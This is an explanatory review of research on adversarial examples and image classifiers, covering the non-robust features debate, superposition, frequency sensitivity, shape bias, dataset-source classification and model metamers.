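These calculations show that non-robust features could exist, not that photographs contain them. Ilyas and colleagues tested for them in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, here a ResNet-50, on ordinary images.
2. Pick a target class t for every training image.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as t.
4. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
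5. Train a new network on these pairs alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled because it contains images such as recognisable cats labelled "deer". If the perturbations were only quirks of the original network, the new network would learn nothing from them about real deer.

The team ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, would change each value by 2.3 steps out of 255. The team chose target classes either at random or by a fixed rule that replaces each class with the next one on the list. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

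| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. On restricted ImageNet, a network that always answered "dog" might score about 58%, because 118 of the 203 original classes in the dataset are dogs. But neither way of choosing targets makes "dog" the most common training label, so training would not have pushed the networks toward always giving that answer.

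The fixed rule is a stricter test. With random targets, the visible content of an image is almost unrelated to its label, so a new network has little to learn from except the perturbation. With fixed targets, every cat is labeled "deer", and the visible content predicts the training labels very well. A network that learns this visible rule will label real cats "deer" and fail on ordinary photographs. A network can reach 43.7% accuracy on those photographs only by relying heavily on the added patterns, even though the visible content looked easier to learn from.

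Ilyas and colleagues checked this by scoring the same network against shifted labels, counting "deer" as the right answer for a cat. It scored 16.2%, well below its 43.7% with true labels. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which ignores most non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting images scored 5.8% with true labels and 65.5% with shifted ones, so it had learned to label images by their visible content, such as calling a visible cat "deer".

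### Removing non-robust features from the data

The same team also built a "robustified" training set, from which it tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image x, it recorded the activations g(x) in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the class scores. It then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated training image to bring its activations close to those of x, by minimising ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂. The resulting image x′ received the label of x. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, any feature that the robust network ignores should not help predict the label in the new set.

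An ordinary network trained on this set without any defence resisted attacks fairly well. The table compares its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images with that of a network trained on a control set, which the team built using an ordinary network.

| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, robustified data | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
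| Ordinary, control data | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The models in the first three rows had the same network design and training method, so the data must account for much of the difference in robustness. But at the larger budget, training on robustified data gave less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training achieved.

Non-robust features could also explain why perturbations made for one network often mislead others. Networks that learn from similar photographs pick up similar patterns, so a perturbation that alters those patterns for one network alters them for others. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target set, which they had made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often misled the designs that had learned most from the set. Five designs make a small sample, but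 this correlation would not be expected if the perturbations exploited quirks of individual networks.

### Leakage, copying and a loose definition

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the paper, with replies from its authors. One comment, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), examined the experiment with random targets. A perturbation towards "deer" might slightly strengthen visible deer features as well as hidden ones, and a classifier could learn from even faint visible features when the labels are otherwise random. Goh measured this effect with ten simple features that he could prove robust. A linear classifier trained on only those features of the random-target set scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

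Goh compares this figure with a total of 88%, the restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, so leakage could account for at least a quarter of its accuracy above guessing. On the fixed-target set, however, the robust features gave 6.8%, worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point and replied that they had designed the fixed-target set to exclude this effect. The lower scores in the table are therefore the main evidence for non-robust features.

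Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new network was copying the original one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the new network has a different design, so the new network cannot simply be recovering the original's parameters. It can still copy the original network's choice of features, but that would help it classify new photographs only if those features predicted the labels of those photographs, which is what the experiment set out to show.

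The definition itself was harder to defend. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) searched for non-robust features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. None of the main directions in which the images vary was both useful and non-robust, but he could construct such features by adding up many weak ones, as in the example with 10,000 features, or by mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, a mixture of a picture's greenness and a meaningless speckle pattern would fit the definition, although all its information comes from the greenness. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) called the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all real images.

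Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such mixtures but argued that the fixed-target experiment rules them out as an explanation. Attacking a mixture would reverse only the speckle. The greenness would still indicate the original class, so the new network would link it to the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition covers, and Goh called finding a better definition an open problem.

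### Perturbations that only one network responds to

Nakkiran then showed that adversarial examples without useful features also exist. To mislead a network f into answering t, he lowered the sum

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first loss falls as f's output moves towards the target t. The second falls as ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, increase their confidence in the true label y. These networks have the same design as f but were trained from different random starting points. The resulting image should fool f but not other networks. Nakkiran tested this attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 2.5, and compared it with ordinary PGD. Both kinds of attack fooled f in more than 98% of cases. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both.

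| Perturbation | Also fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after relabelling, true labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned the visible rule and almost nothing about the true classes. His second loss term may partly explain this, because it strengthens evidence for the original class. But the perturbations barely affected newly trained networks, which is hard to explain if the perturbations contained patterns that any good classifier would use.

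The PGD rows also qualify the original result, because under the L∞ budget the network classified images by the visible rule more often than by the hidden patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse with their small L2 budget. Networks can learn from non-robust features when the robust ones are misleading, but which kind they rely on more depends on the attack used to make the training set.

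Nakkiran also built a task whose data, he argued, contain no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a brightness scale from −1 to +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then reversed its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data, so its vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels.

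Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They wanted to show that even if the faults in models were fixed, some vulnerability would remain as long as models learn non-robust features. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other models and that a new network learns nothing useful from them, which is consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' explanation of transfer.

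During the debate, Nakkiran swapped the roles of the labels and inferred that an attacker could make a trained classifier give shifted answers by invisibly perturbing every training image, even if every label stayed correct. He estimated a success rate of 43.7% from the CIFAR-10 figures.

### Do the patterns help other ways of learning?

All these experiments train networks to predict labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn from images without labels. They tried three ways of training such networks. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar descriptions to different crops and recolourings of the same picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise.

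Li and colleagues used Ilyas and colleagues' procedure to build robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained a network on each version with each training method, then fitted a linear classifier to the network's activations. To compare the training methods, they divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on natural images. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the natural accuracy under every method, while non-robust features fell as low as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features kept 65% with ordinary labelled training but only 14% with the diffusion model.

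Adversarial perturbations transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different learning methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method.

This finding narrows the original claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues define "useful" as correlated with the label, and a pattern can be correlated with the label even if a particular method fails to learn it. Contrastive learning, for instance, teaches a network to ignore changes caused by cropping or recolouring a picture, which may prevent it from learning faint patterns. But the poor transfer is evidence against the idea that any competent image model will learn the same non-robust features.

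Li and colleagues also tested the robustified data with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Ordinary training on data from an L2-robust network gave 18.9% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%. Contrastive learning on robustified data gave only 0.2% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. They took this as a sign that the vulnerability doesn't come from the data alone.

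### How common is each kind of adversarial example?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a measure for counting how many perturbations use shared features and how many exploit a single network's faults. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more with the same design and data but different random starting points, and averaged their outputs. They measured how much the perturbation changed this average and divided the result by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the image belonged to a different class, while a score near 0 means that their average output hardly changes, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*.

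The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 networks that scored below 0.10.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The weakest attacks that succeed on an ordinary network often exploit bugs, but attacks at the usual budget of 8/255 almost never do. Exploiting a bug often takes a smaller change to the image than altering the shared features. This helps reconcile the two sides of the 2019 debate, because experiments with different budgets produce different mixtures of the two kinds of attack.

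The two kinds also differ in how easily small changes to the image undo their effect. Crawford and colleagues applied small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to images with perturbations of 16/255. Images made with ordinary PGD kept their false label 95% of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method kept it 4% of the time and went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

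Some training methods reduce bugs but leave the shared features just as easy to alter. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its parameters do not raise the loss much, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. The average change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013 of the pixel range, compared with 0.051 in an adversarially trained network.

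Crawford and colleagues also respond to Li and colleagues about robustified data. In their replication, a network trained on such data had 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. If robustifying the data had removed all non-robust features, most of the successful attacks should have been bugs, but only 9.6% scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the robustified images still contain non-robust features, which networks learn again under ordinary training. The low robustness would then result from incomplete filtering and would not show that robust features are insufficient.

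That conclusion assumes that agreement between networks indicates a pattern in the data. Networks with the same design and training procedure might also share faults, which this measure would count as features. The relabelling experiment is a partial check, because networks trained on the less transferable perturbations did much worse on ordinary images. Crawford and colleagues reproduced that result and describe the two kinds of perturbation as ends of a continuous range.

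### Storing more features than there are dimensions

*Superposition*, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, is one proposed explanation of how a network stores its features and why so small a change to an image can activate the wrong ones. A layer with n activations represents an image as a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the point's distance along that direction is the feature's strength. At most n directions can be perpendicular to one another. If a layer stores more than n features, some of their directions overlap, and activating one feature partly activates others, an effect called interference.

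If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, reading feature j from the activations h gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every other feature i.

Suppose 200 other features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05. An ordinary image might fully activate five of them, which adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the target feature's reading. The network can learn to subtract a fixed amount to cancel that. An attacker who activates all 200 at a strength of only 0.1 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as the target feature at full strength. Thousands of small pixel changes add up in the same way, but here the sum is over features inside the network.

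Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. When features are rarely active together, they seldom interfere, so the network stores more of them than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. When every feature is active in every input, the network doesn't use superposition. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks, varying how often the features were active, and attacked them with changes of 10% of the input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, apart from a dip where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

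They also varied robustness and measured superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features the toy networks stored per dimension. In one pair of networks they examined in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

The experiments on real photographs used ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets from 0 to 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so the analysis relied on a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. With the same number of entries, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately. Perturbed images also activated more dictionary entries than clean ones. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the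 average from 126 to 351, while the one-step gradient-sign attack raised it only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that their ResNet18 evidence is indirect, since they cannot change superposition in a real network to see whether robustness changes as a result. Adversarial training may make activations easier to reconstruct by discarding information, whether or not it reduces interference. An autoencoder trained on clean images may also need more entries for any unusual image. The toy experiment has a confound too, because varying how often features are active also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend rather than create it.

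*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in October 2025 and later at the conference ICML, makes the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. The main experiment uses an artificial task in which each class has its own group of input numbers and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must squeeze the inputs through fewer dimensions than there are classes. Since the correct answer can be recalculated after any change to the input, a prediction that changes when the correct answer does not is certainly an error.

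For this network, Stevinson and colleagues derived the small change that best moves an input from class j to class k. It is proportional to Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₖ and wⱼ are the directions the network uses to compute the scores for the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found matched this formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0. Attacks transferred between networks in up to 98% of cases when the networks arranged their features similarly, and in 5% when they arranged them differently.

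The close match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so PGD should find it with or without superposition. With superposition, the attack also changes inputs belonging to unrelated classes, because their directions overlap with wₖ − wⱼ. The transfer result is more informative, since it links an attack's success to the arrangement of the features. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted structure in image classifiers, including some in which they inserted a narrow layer before the class scores.

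### Which claims are compatible?

The work of Ilyas and colleagues supports the view that photographs can contain non-robust features that predict their labels. Nakkiran's work supports the view that a network can also have faults that attackers exploit without touching those features. Both can be true, so the results conflict less than the papers' titles do. Superposition is compatible with both findings because it concerns how a network stores features of any kind. Interference between stored features could make useful features easy to reach with a small perturbation, and it could also create faults that vary from one network to another. The geometric account is also compatible with both, since it describes where a class's region lies in image space, whatever patterns place an image inside it.

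Stronger versions of these claims do conflict. The relabelling results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are only faults, and Nakkiran's perturbations contradict the idea that they all exploit useful features. Gorton and Lewis raise the possibility that superposition is the primary cause. Superposition cannot be necessary for adversarial examples, because the classifier that averages 10,000 weak features stores nothing in superposition and an attacker can still reverse almost all its answers. How much superposition contributes in real networks has not been measured. The disagreement with Li and colleagues is partly about the meaning of "useful", since a pattern can predict labels and still be of little use for anything else.

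### Artefact or knowledge?

Even if a hidden pattern predicts labels reliably, it is unclear whether a network that uses it has learned something about the objects it labels, such as cats and deer. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued for a third possibility besides real signals and faults of the model. Some of the patterns may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between how a network processes data and how the data is structured.

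Buckner compares the hidden patterns to lens flare in a photograph. Light passing through the lens of a working camera can create bright streaks that are not objects in the scene. These streaks can mislead a viewer who takes them for objects, but someone who understands how they form can use them to work out where the sun was. Similarly, a network's hidden patterns might carry information that people could use once they knew how the patterns arise and when they fail.

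Buckner asks whether predictive patterns that people cannot interpret should count as artefacts of the machine or as knowledge that only the machine can obtain. On this view, discarding all such patterns could throw away real discoveries, while trusting every pattern that predicts well could build errors into science. Testing the model on new photographs from the same collection cannot settle the question, because an artefact may predict just as well there.

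## Which parts of an image do classifiers use that people do not?

Attacks show which patterns can change a classifier's answer, but not which patterns it relies on in unaltered photographs. To identify the patterns it relies on, researchers filter out part of an image, mask part of it with noise, or combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, then compare how networks and people respond. Other researchers look for information in ordinary photographs that networks can extract and people cannot.

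### Splitting an image by spatial frequency

An image is a sum of stripe patterns, each with its own spatial frequency, direction, strength and position. The Fourier transform finds the strength and position of each pattern, and the inverse transform adds the patterns together to give back the image. A low-pass filter sets the strength of every pattern above a chosen frequency to zero before the inverse transform, which leaves only the broad shapes. A high-pass filter removes the low frequencies instead and leaves the fine detail. If both filters use the same cut-off, the two filtered images add up, pixel by pixel, to the original.

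Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the cut-off by a radius r. A stripe pattern with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it counts as low-frequency if

√(u² + v²) ≤ r,

and as high-frequency otherwise. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels with r = 12, the high-frequency part contains only stripes that repeat at least every 2.7 pixels.

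Low frequencies dominate natural photographs, so a severe high-pass filter, which removes them, leaves an image that looks almost blank. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained networks on severely filtered ImageNet photographs and tested them on photographs filtered the same way. Networks trained on high-pass-filtered photographs classified more than 50% of the test photographs correctly, using detail that the researchers describe as nearly invisible to people. Networks trained on low-pass-filtered photographs, which showed only blobs of colour, classified more than 30% correctly. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

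People see little in the high-pass images partly because the contrast is so low. Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make the detail visible in print, and they did not test whether people could name the objects in the rescaled images. The result shows that networks can learn from detail too faint for people to make out, but people might be able to use the same detail at higher contrast. The networks were also trained only on fine detail, so the experiment cannot show whether an ordinary network uses such detail when broad shapes are available.

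Wang and colleagues present eight test images, each split at r = 12 into a low-frequency and a high-frequency part. A ResNet18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified the originals and their high-frequency parts correctly but got the low-frequency parts wrong. To people, the low-frequency part looks almost the same as the original, while the high-frequency part is barely perceptible. On these images, the network's correct answers depended on the fine detail. The researchers chose the eight images to illustrate the effect, so this selection does not show how often it happens.

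In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of the CIFAR-10 training images, then tested them on unfiltered images.

| Frequencies in the training images | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 12 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, up to r | 61.7% | 71.5% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| High, above r | 20.0% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 12.8% |

Guessing would score 10%. Most of the networks trained on high frequencies had learned almost nothing that carried over to ordinary images, although they fitted at least 93.8% of their training images. This seems to contradict the ImageNet result, but only Yin and colleagues filtered the test images as well. Wang and colleagues' unfiltered test images contained strong low frequencies that were absent from the training images and may have masked the fine detail. The low scores are therefore only weak evidence that fine detail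 carries little information about the label.

In ordinary training, networks seem to learn broad, low-frequency patterns first. After one pass through the training data, a network already classified about 40% of the training images correctly when a filter had removed all frequencies above r = 4. A network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, barely learned these low frequencies.

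Fine detail can also make a network perform worse. Wang and colleagues tested an object detector, which locates objects as well as naming them, on 5,000 photographs. Removing the high frequencies lowered its average score from 35.6% to 27.5%, but in 1,684 of the photographs it detected some objects better without the fine detail. The researchers inspected these pictures and saw no apparent reason for the improvement.

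### Adversarial perturbations are not all high-frequency

Adversarial perturbations can include coarse patterns as well as fine detail, although findings like these fit the common belief that they consist of fine detail. Yin and colleagues computed a PGD perturbation for every image in a test set and took the Fourier transform of the successful ones. For an ordinary network, the perturbations covered all frequencies about evenly, which gives them more fine detail than photographs have. For an adversarially trained network, they lay mostly at low frequencies, much like the content of the photographs.

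The same study measured sensitivity by adding one stripe pattern at a time to the test images, always with the same L2 norm. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest. An attacker who cannot use fine detail can still search for a perturbation at lower frequencies. Yin and colleagues therefore argue that JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, should not be expected to protect a network against the worst perturbations. On ImageNet, some strong stripe patterns, made without calculating gradients, cut accuracy to below 10% while the photographs remained recognisable.

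Networks are not all vulnerable to changes at the same frequencies. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) took the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the image. They found that each network was consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the dataset, the training method and the network's design.

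### How wide a band do people and networks use?

Critical band masking covers frequencies in an image with noise instead of filtering them out. The noise should harm recognition most at the frequencies an observer depends on. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) used this method to compare 14 people with 76 networks in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

The images were greyscale ImageNet photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven, reduced to 20% of their original contrast. The researchers added noise from one of seven frequency bands to each photograph. Each band was an octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest, and the bands' centres ran from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. People could look at each picture for as long as they liked before choosing a category.

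For each band, the researchers found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%, and fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results. The width of this curve at half its height is the observer's bandwidth. People had a bandwidth of 1.0 octave, in line with earlier measurements for letters and stripe patterns. The networks' bandwidths ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer (a design that divides the image into patches and compares them), to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each octave doubles the frequency, so the highest frequency in the human band is twice the lowest, while in the networks' bands it is about 5 to 63 times the lowest.

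The networks relied on a wider band of spatial frequencies than people do, including both finer and coarser patterns. People typically rely most on frequencies of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which in these 224-by-224-pixel images correspond to stripes that repeat every four to eight pixels. Noise finer or coarser than this disrupted the networks at strengths that people tolerated.

Masking measures which noise disrupts recognition, which may differ from the information an observer uses. A network might use little information from very low frequencies and still fail when noise there causes activations unlike those it produced in training. Subramanian and colleagues also point out that, in people, removing frequencies from an image gives different results from masking them with noise.

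### Texture and shape

Texture is visible to everyone, but networks and people may give it different weight. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced a test in which each picture combines the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The *shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

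where N_shape counts the images an observer assigned to the shape's category and N_texture those assigned to the texture's category.

Subramanian and colleagues also ran this test of shape bias on their 76 networks, and report that people score 0.99. Most of the networks scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Vision transformers scored higher, as did very large convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. Networks with a narrower frequency band tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and adding the curve's height and centre raised this to 51%. This is a correlation, so it does not establish that narrowing a network's band would make it rely on shape.

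More recent work has looked for training methods that strengthen the shape bias:

- *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trains networks on images that imitate how human vision develops.
- *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes generative models, which learn what images look like and not only how to label them, as leaning much more towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. The balance varied widely from one kind of object to another.
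- *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used language to guide the training of image models and tested them on its own conflict images, made from Tiny-ImageNet. Standard models mostly followed texture, while the language-guided ones shifted markedly towards shape.

These results show that texture bias is not inevitable, but they come from specially trained models and don't show how the large vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 would score. Scores are also hard to compare across studies. For example, Subramanian and colleagues averaged over object categories, whereas *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* reports the median across categories.

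Shape bias is calculated only from the images where a network names either the shape or the texture, so it doesn't measure how often the network recognises shapes. A network that names the shape in 90 of 100 images and the texture in the other 10 has a shape bias of 0.9. A network that names the shape in 9 images, the texture in 1 and something else in the other 90 has the same shape bias, although it can hardly recognise shapes.

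The test images may also exaggerate texture bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture contains outlines from the texture's category, so an answer counted as "texture" may rest on shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) notes that the conflicting texture also fills the background in the standard images. An ordinary ResNet-50 follows the texture in 70% to 80% of trials. Removing the texture from the background but not from the object raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on restyled images does. Part of the measured texture bias may therefore come from how much of the picture the texture covers.

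Even a perfect version of the test would measure only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict. In ordinary photographs, a cat's shape and fur both indicate a cat, and a network with a low shape bias may still use both.

### Networks that can tell where a photograph came from

Ordinary photographs can contain information unrelated to the objects in them. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large collections of internet images a picture came from. The collections, all meant to be broad and varied, were YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both images from the wider web paired with text). After training on a million images from each, the network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

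Twenty volunteers, all machine learning researchers, tried the same task on 100 images each. They had no time limit and could browse the labelled training images while deciding. They averaged 45.4%, and only two scored above 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest.

The amount of training explains some of this gap, since no volunteer could study three million images. A network trained on only 10,000 images from each collection scored 43.2%, about the same as the volunteers. Cropping, recolouring and mixing those training images raised the score to 72.4%, so 10,000 images per collection contain much more usable information than people found. A network with only 7,000 parameters also reached 72.4% when trained on the full set, so the task does not need a large network.

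One possible explanation is that each collection has its own faint technical traces, for example from JPEG compression. Liu and He tested this by degrading all the training and test images and training new networks. Accuracy was still 75.1% with strong noise, 78.1% with strong blur and 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. Technical traces are therefore not necessary for high accuracy. The original network may still have used them, since the experiment only shows what new networks can learn from degraded images.

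Memorisation cannot explain how the network identified which dataset an image came from, because it succeeded on images it had not seen. Liu and He also split a single dataset at random into three parts, and networks trained to tell the parts apart did no better than chance on new images. Dataset classifiers also learn something about the content of pictures. A linear classifier fitted to the activations of a frozen dataset classifier identified the ImageNet class of 27.7% of photographs, compared with 6.7% for a network with random parameters.

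The hidden information may therefore be largely visible things, such as subjects, backgrounds and styles, that are slightly more common in one collection than in another. The volunteers noticed a few of these, including white backgrounds in DataComp and people in YFCC, but could not combine them into a reliable judgement. Liu and He say the exact form of the differences is still largely unclear. Researchers have since used the same kind of test on many other collections, including 15 public sets of brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

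### Traces of cameras and processing

An *acquisition signature* is a trace left in an image by the device, its settings, the processing or the site. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for such traces in 47 image encoders. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use for classification or search. Without changing the encoders, they trained a linear classifier on each one's output to predict how the picture had been taken or processed.

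The researchers applied one of six levels of JPEG compression, three levels of sharpening or three amounts of resizing to ImageNet photographs, often too subtly for people to notice. With the best encoders of the same type as CLIP, the classifier identified the level more than 80% of the time for each kind of processing, compared with 17% by guessing for compression and 33% for sharpening and resizing.

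Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects, so a classifier might infer the camera from the subject, such as a bird. Ramos and colleagues reduced this risk by covering the central 95% of each photograph, which left too little for the encoders to recognise objects. They also trained and tested on images from different photographers. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Predictions based on every CLIP-type encoder were right more than 20% of the time, and for some encoders more than 30%.

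Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the trace in the encoder's output changes the label an image receives. They classified each ImageNet test photograph by the labels of the ten training photographs with the most similar encoder outputs. In one arrangement, the training photographs of the correct class had a different level of compression from the test photograph, while those of all other classes had the same level. In another, only those of the correct class had the same level as the test photograph. The arrangement strongly affected accuracy for some encoders, mainly CLIP-type ones, and matching compression could help or harm accuracy depending on which classes had it.

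Accuracy was typically only slightly lower when the researchers assigned compression levels at random than when they compressed every image identically. The compression trace therefore reduces accuracy most when it is correlated with the label, because a classifier can then use it as a shortcut. The two extreme arrangements show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it does in practice.

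A second experiment used 730 pairs of photographs of the same scene, one taken with a modern smartphone and the other with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph and had to find its partner among pictures of other scenes. Some encoders did this almost perfectly when those pictures came from the partner's type of camera. When they came from the first photograph's type of camera instead, the success rate of one of these encoders fell below 85%, because it rated a different scene taken with a similar camera as the closer match. Differences in subject cannot explain the drop, because both photographs in a pair show the same scene.

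Encoders trained without labels or text, usually with heavy cropping and recolouring, were the least affected by image processing. Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model with and without these alterations and found that they reduced the traces of processing. The team could not establish the cause for the published encoders, whose training data are often private.

### Changes that people see and networks miss

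The opposite mismatch, called excessive invariance, occurs when a change that is obvious to people leaves a network's response the same. For example, the network still gave Borji's distorted images their original labels after people could no longer recognise them. That example covers only the network's final answers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a test that also covers the stages inside a network.

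In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A *model metamer* is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, a program adjusts pixels until the activations match, much as Ilyas and colleagues did for their robustified images, but starts from random noise. Because each stage receives its input only from earlier stages, activations that match at one stage also match at all later ones, and the network gives both images the same label.

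If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore when recognising objects, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object. Feather and colleagues tested this with ten vision networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. In each of two experiments, about 20 people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from late network stages at close to chance, and many of these images looked like noise. The networks recognised these metamers as accurately as the original photographs.

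The test is meaningful only if the activations match closely, and their correlations were generally close to 1, far higher than for random pairs of photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. Some changes to training or design made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though never as easy as natural images.

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. The other networks tended to recognise the same metamers that people could. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore comes from peculiarities of individual networks, not from anything that recognising objects requires. Nakkiran's perturbations revealed similar peculiarities, since they fooled only the network they were made for.

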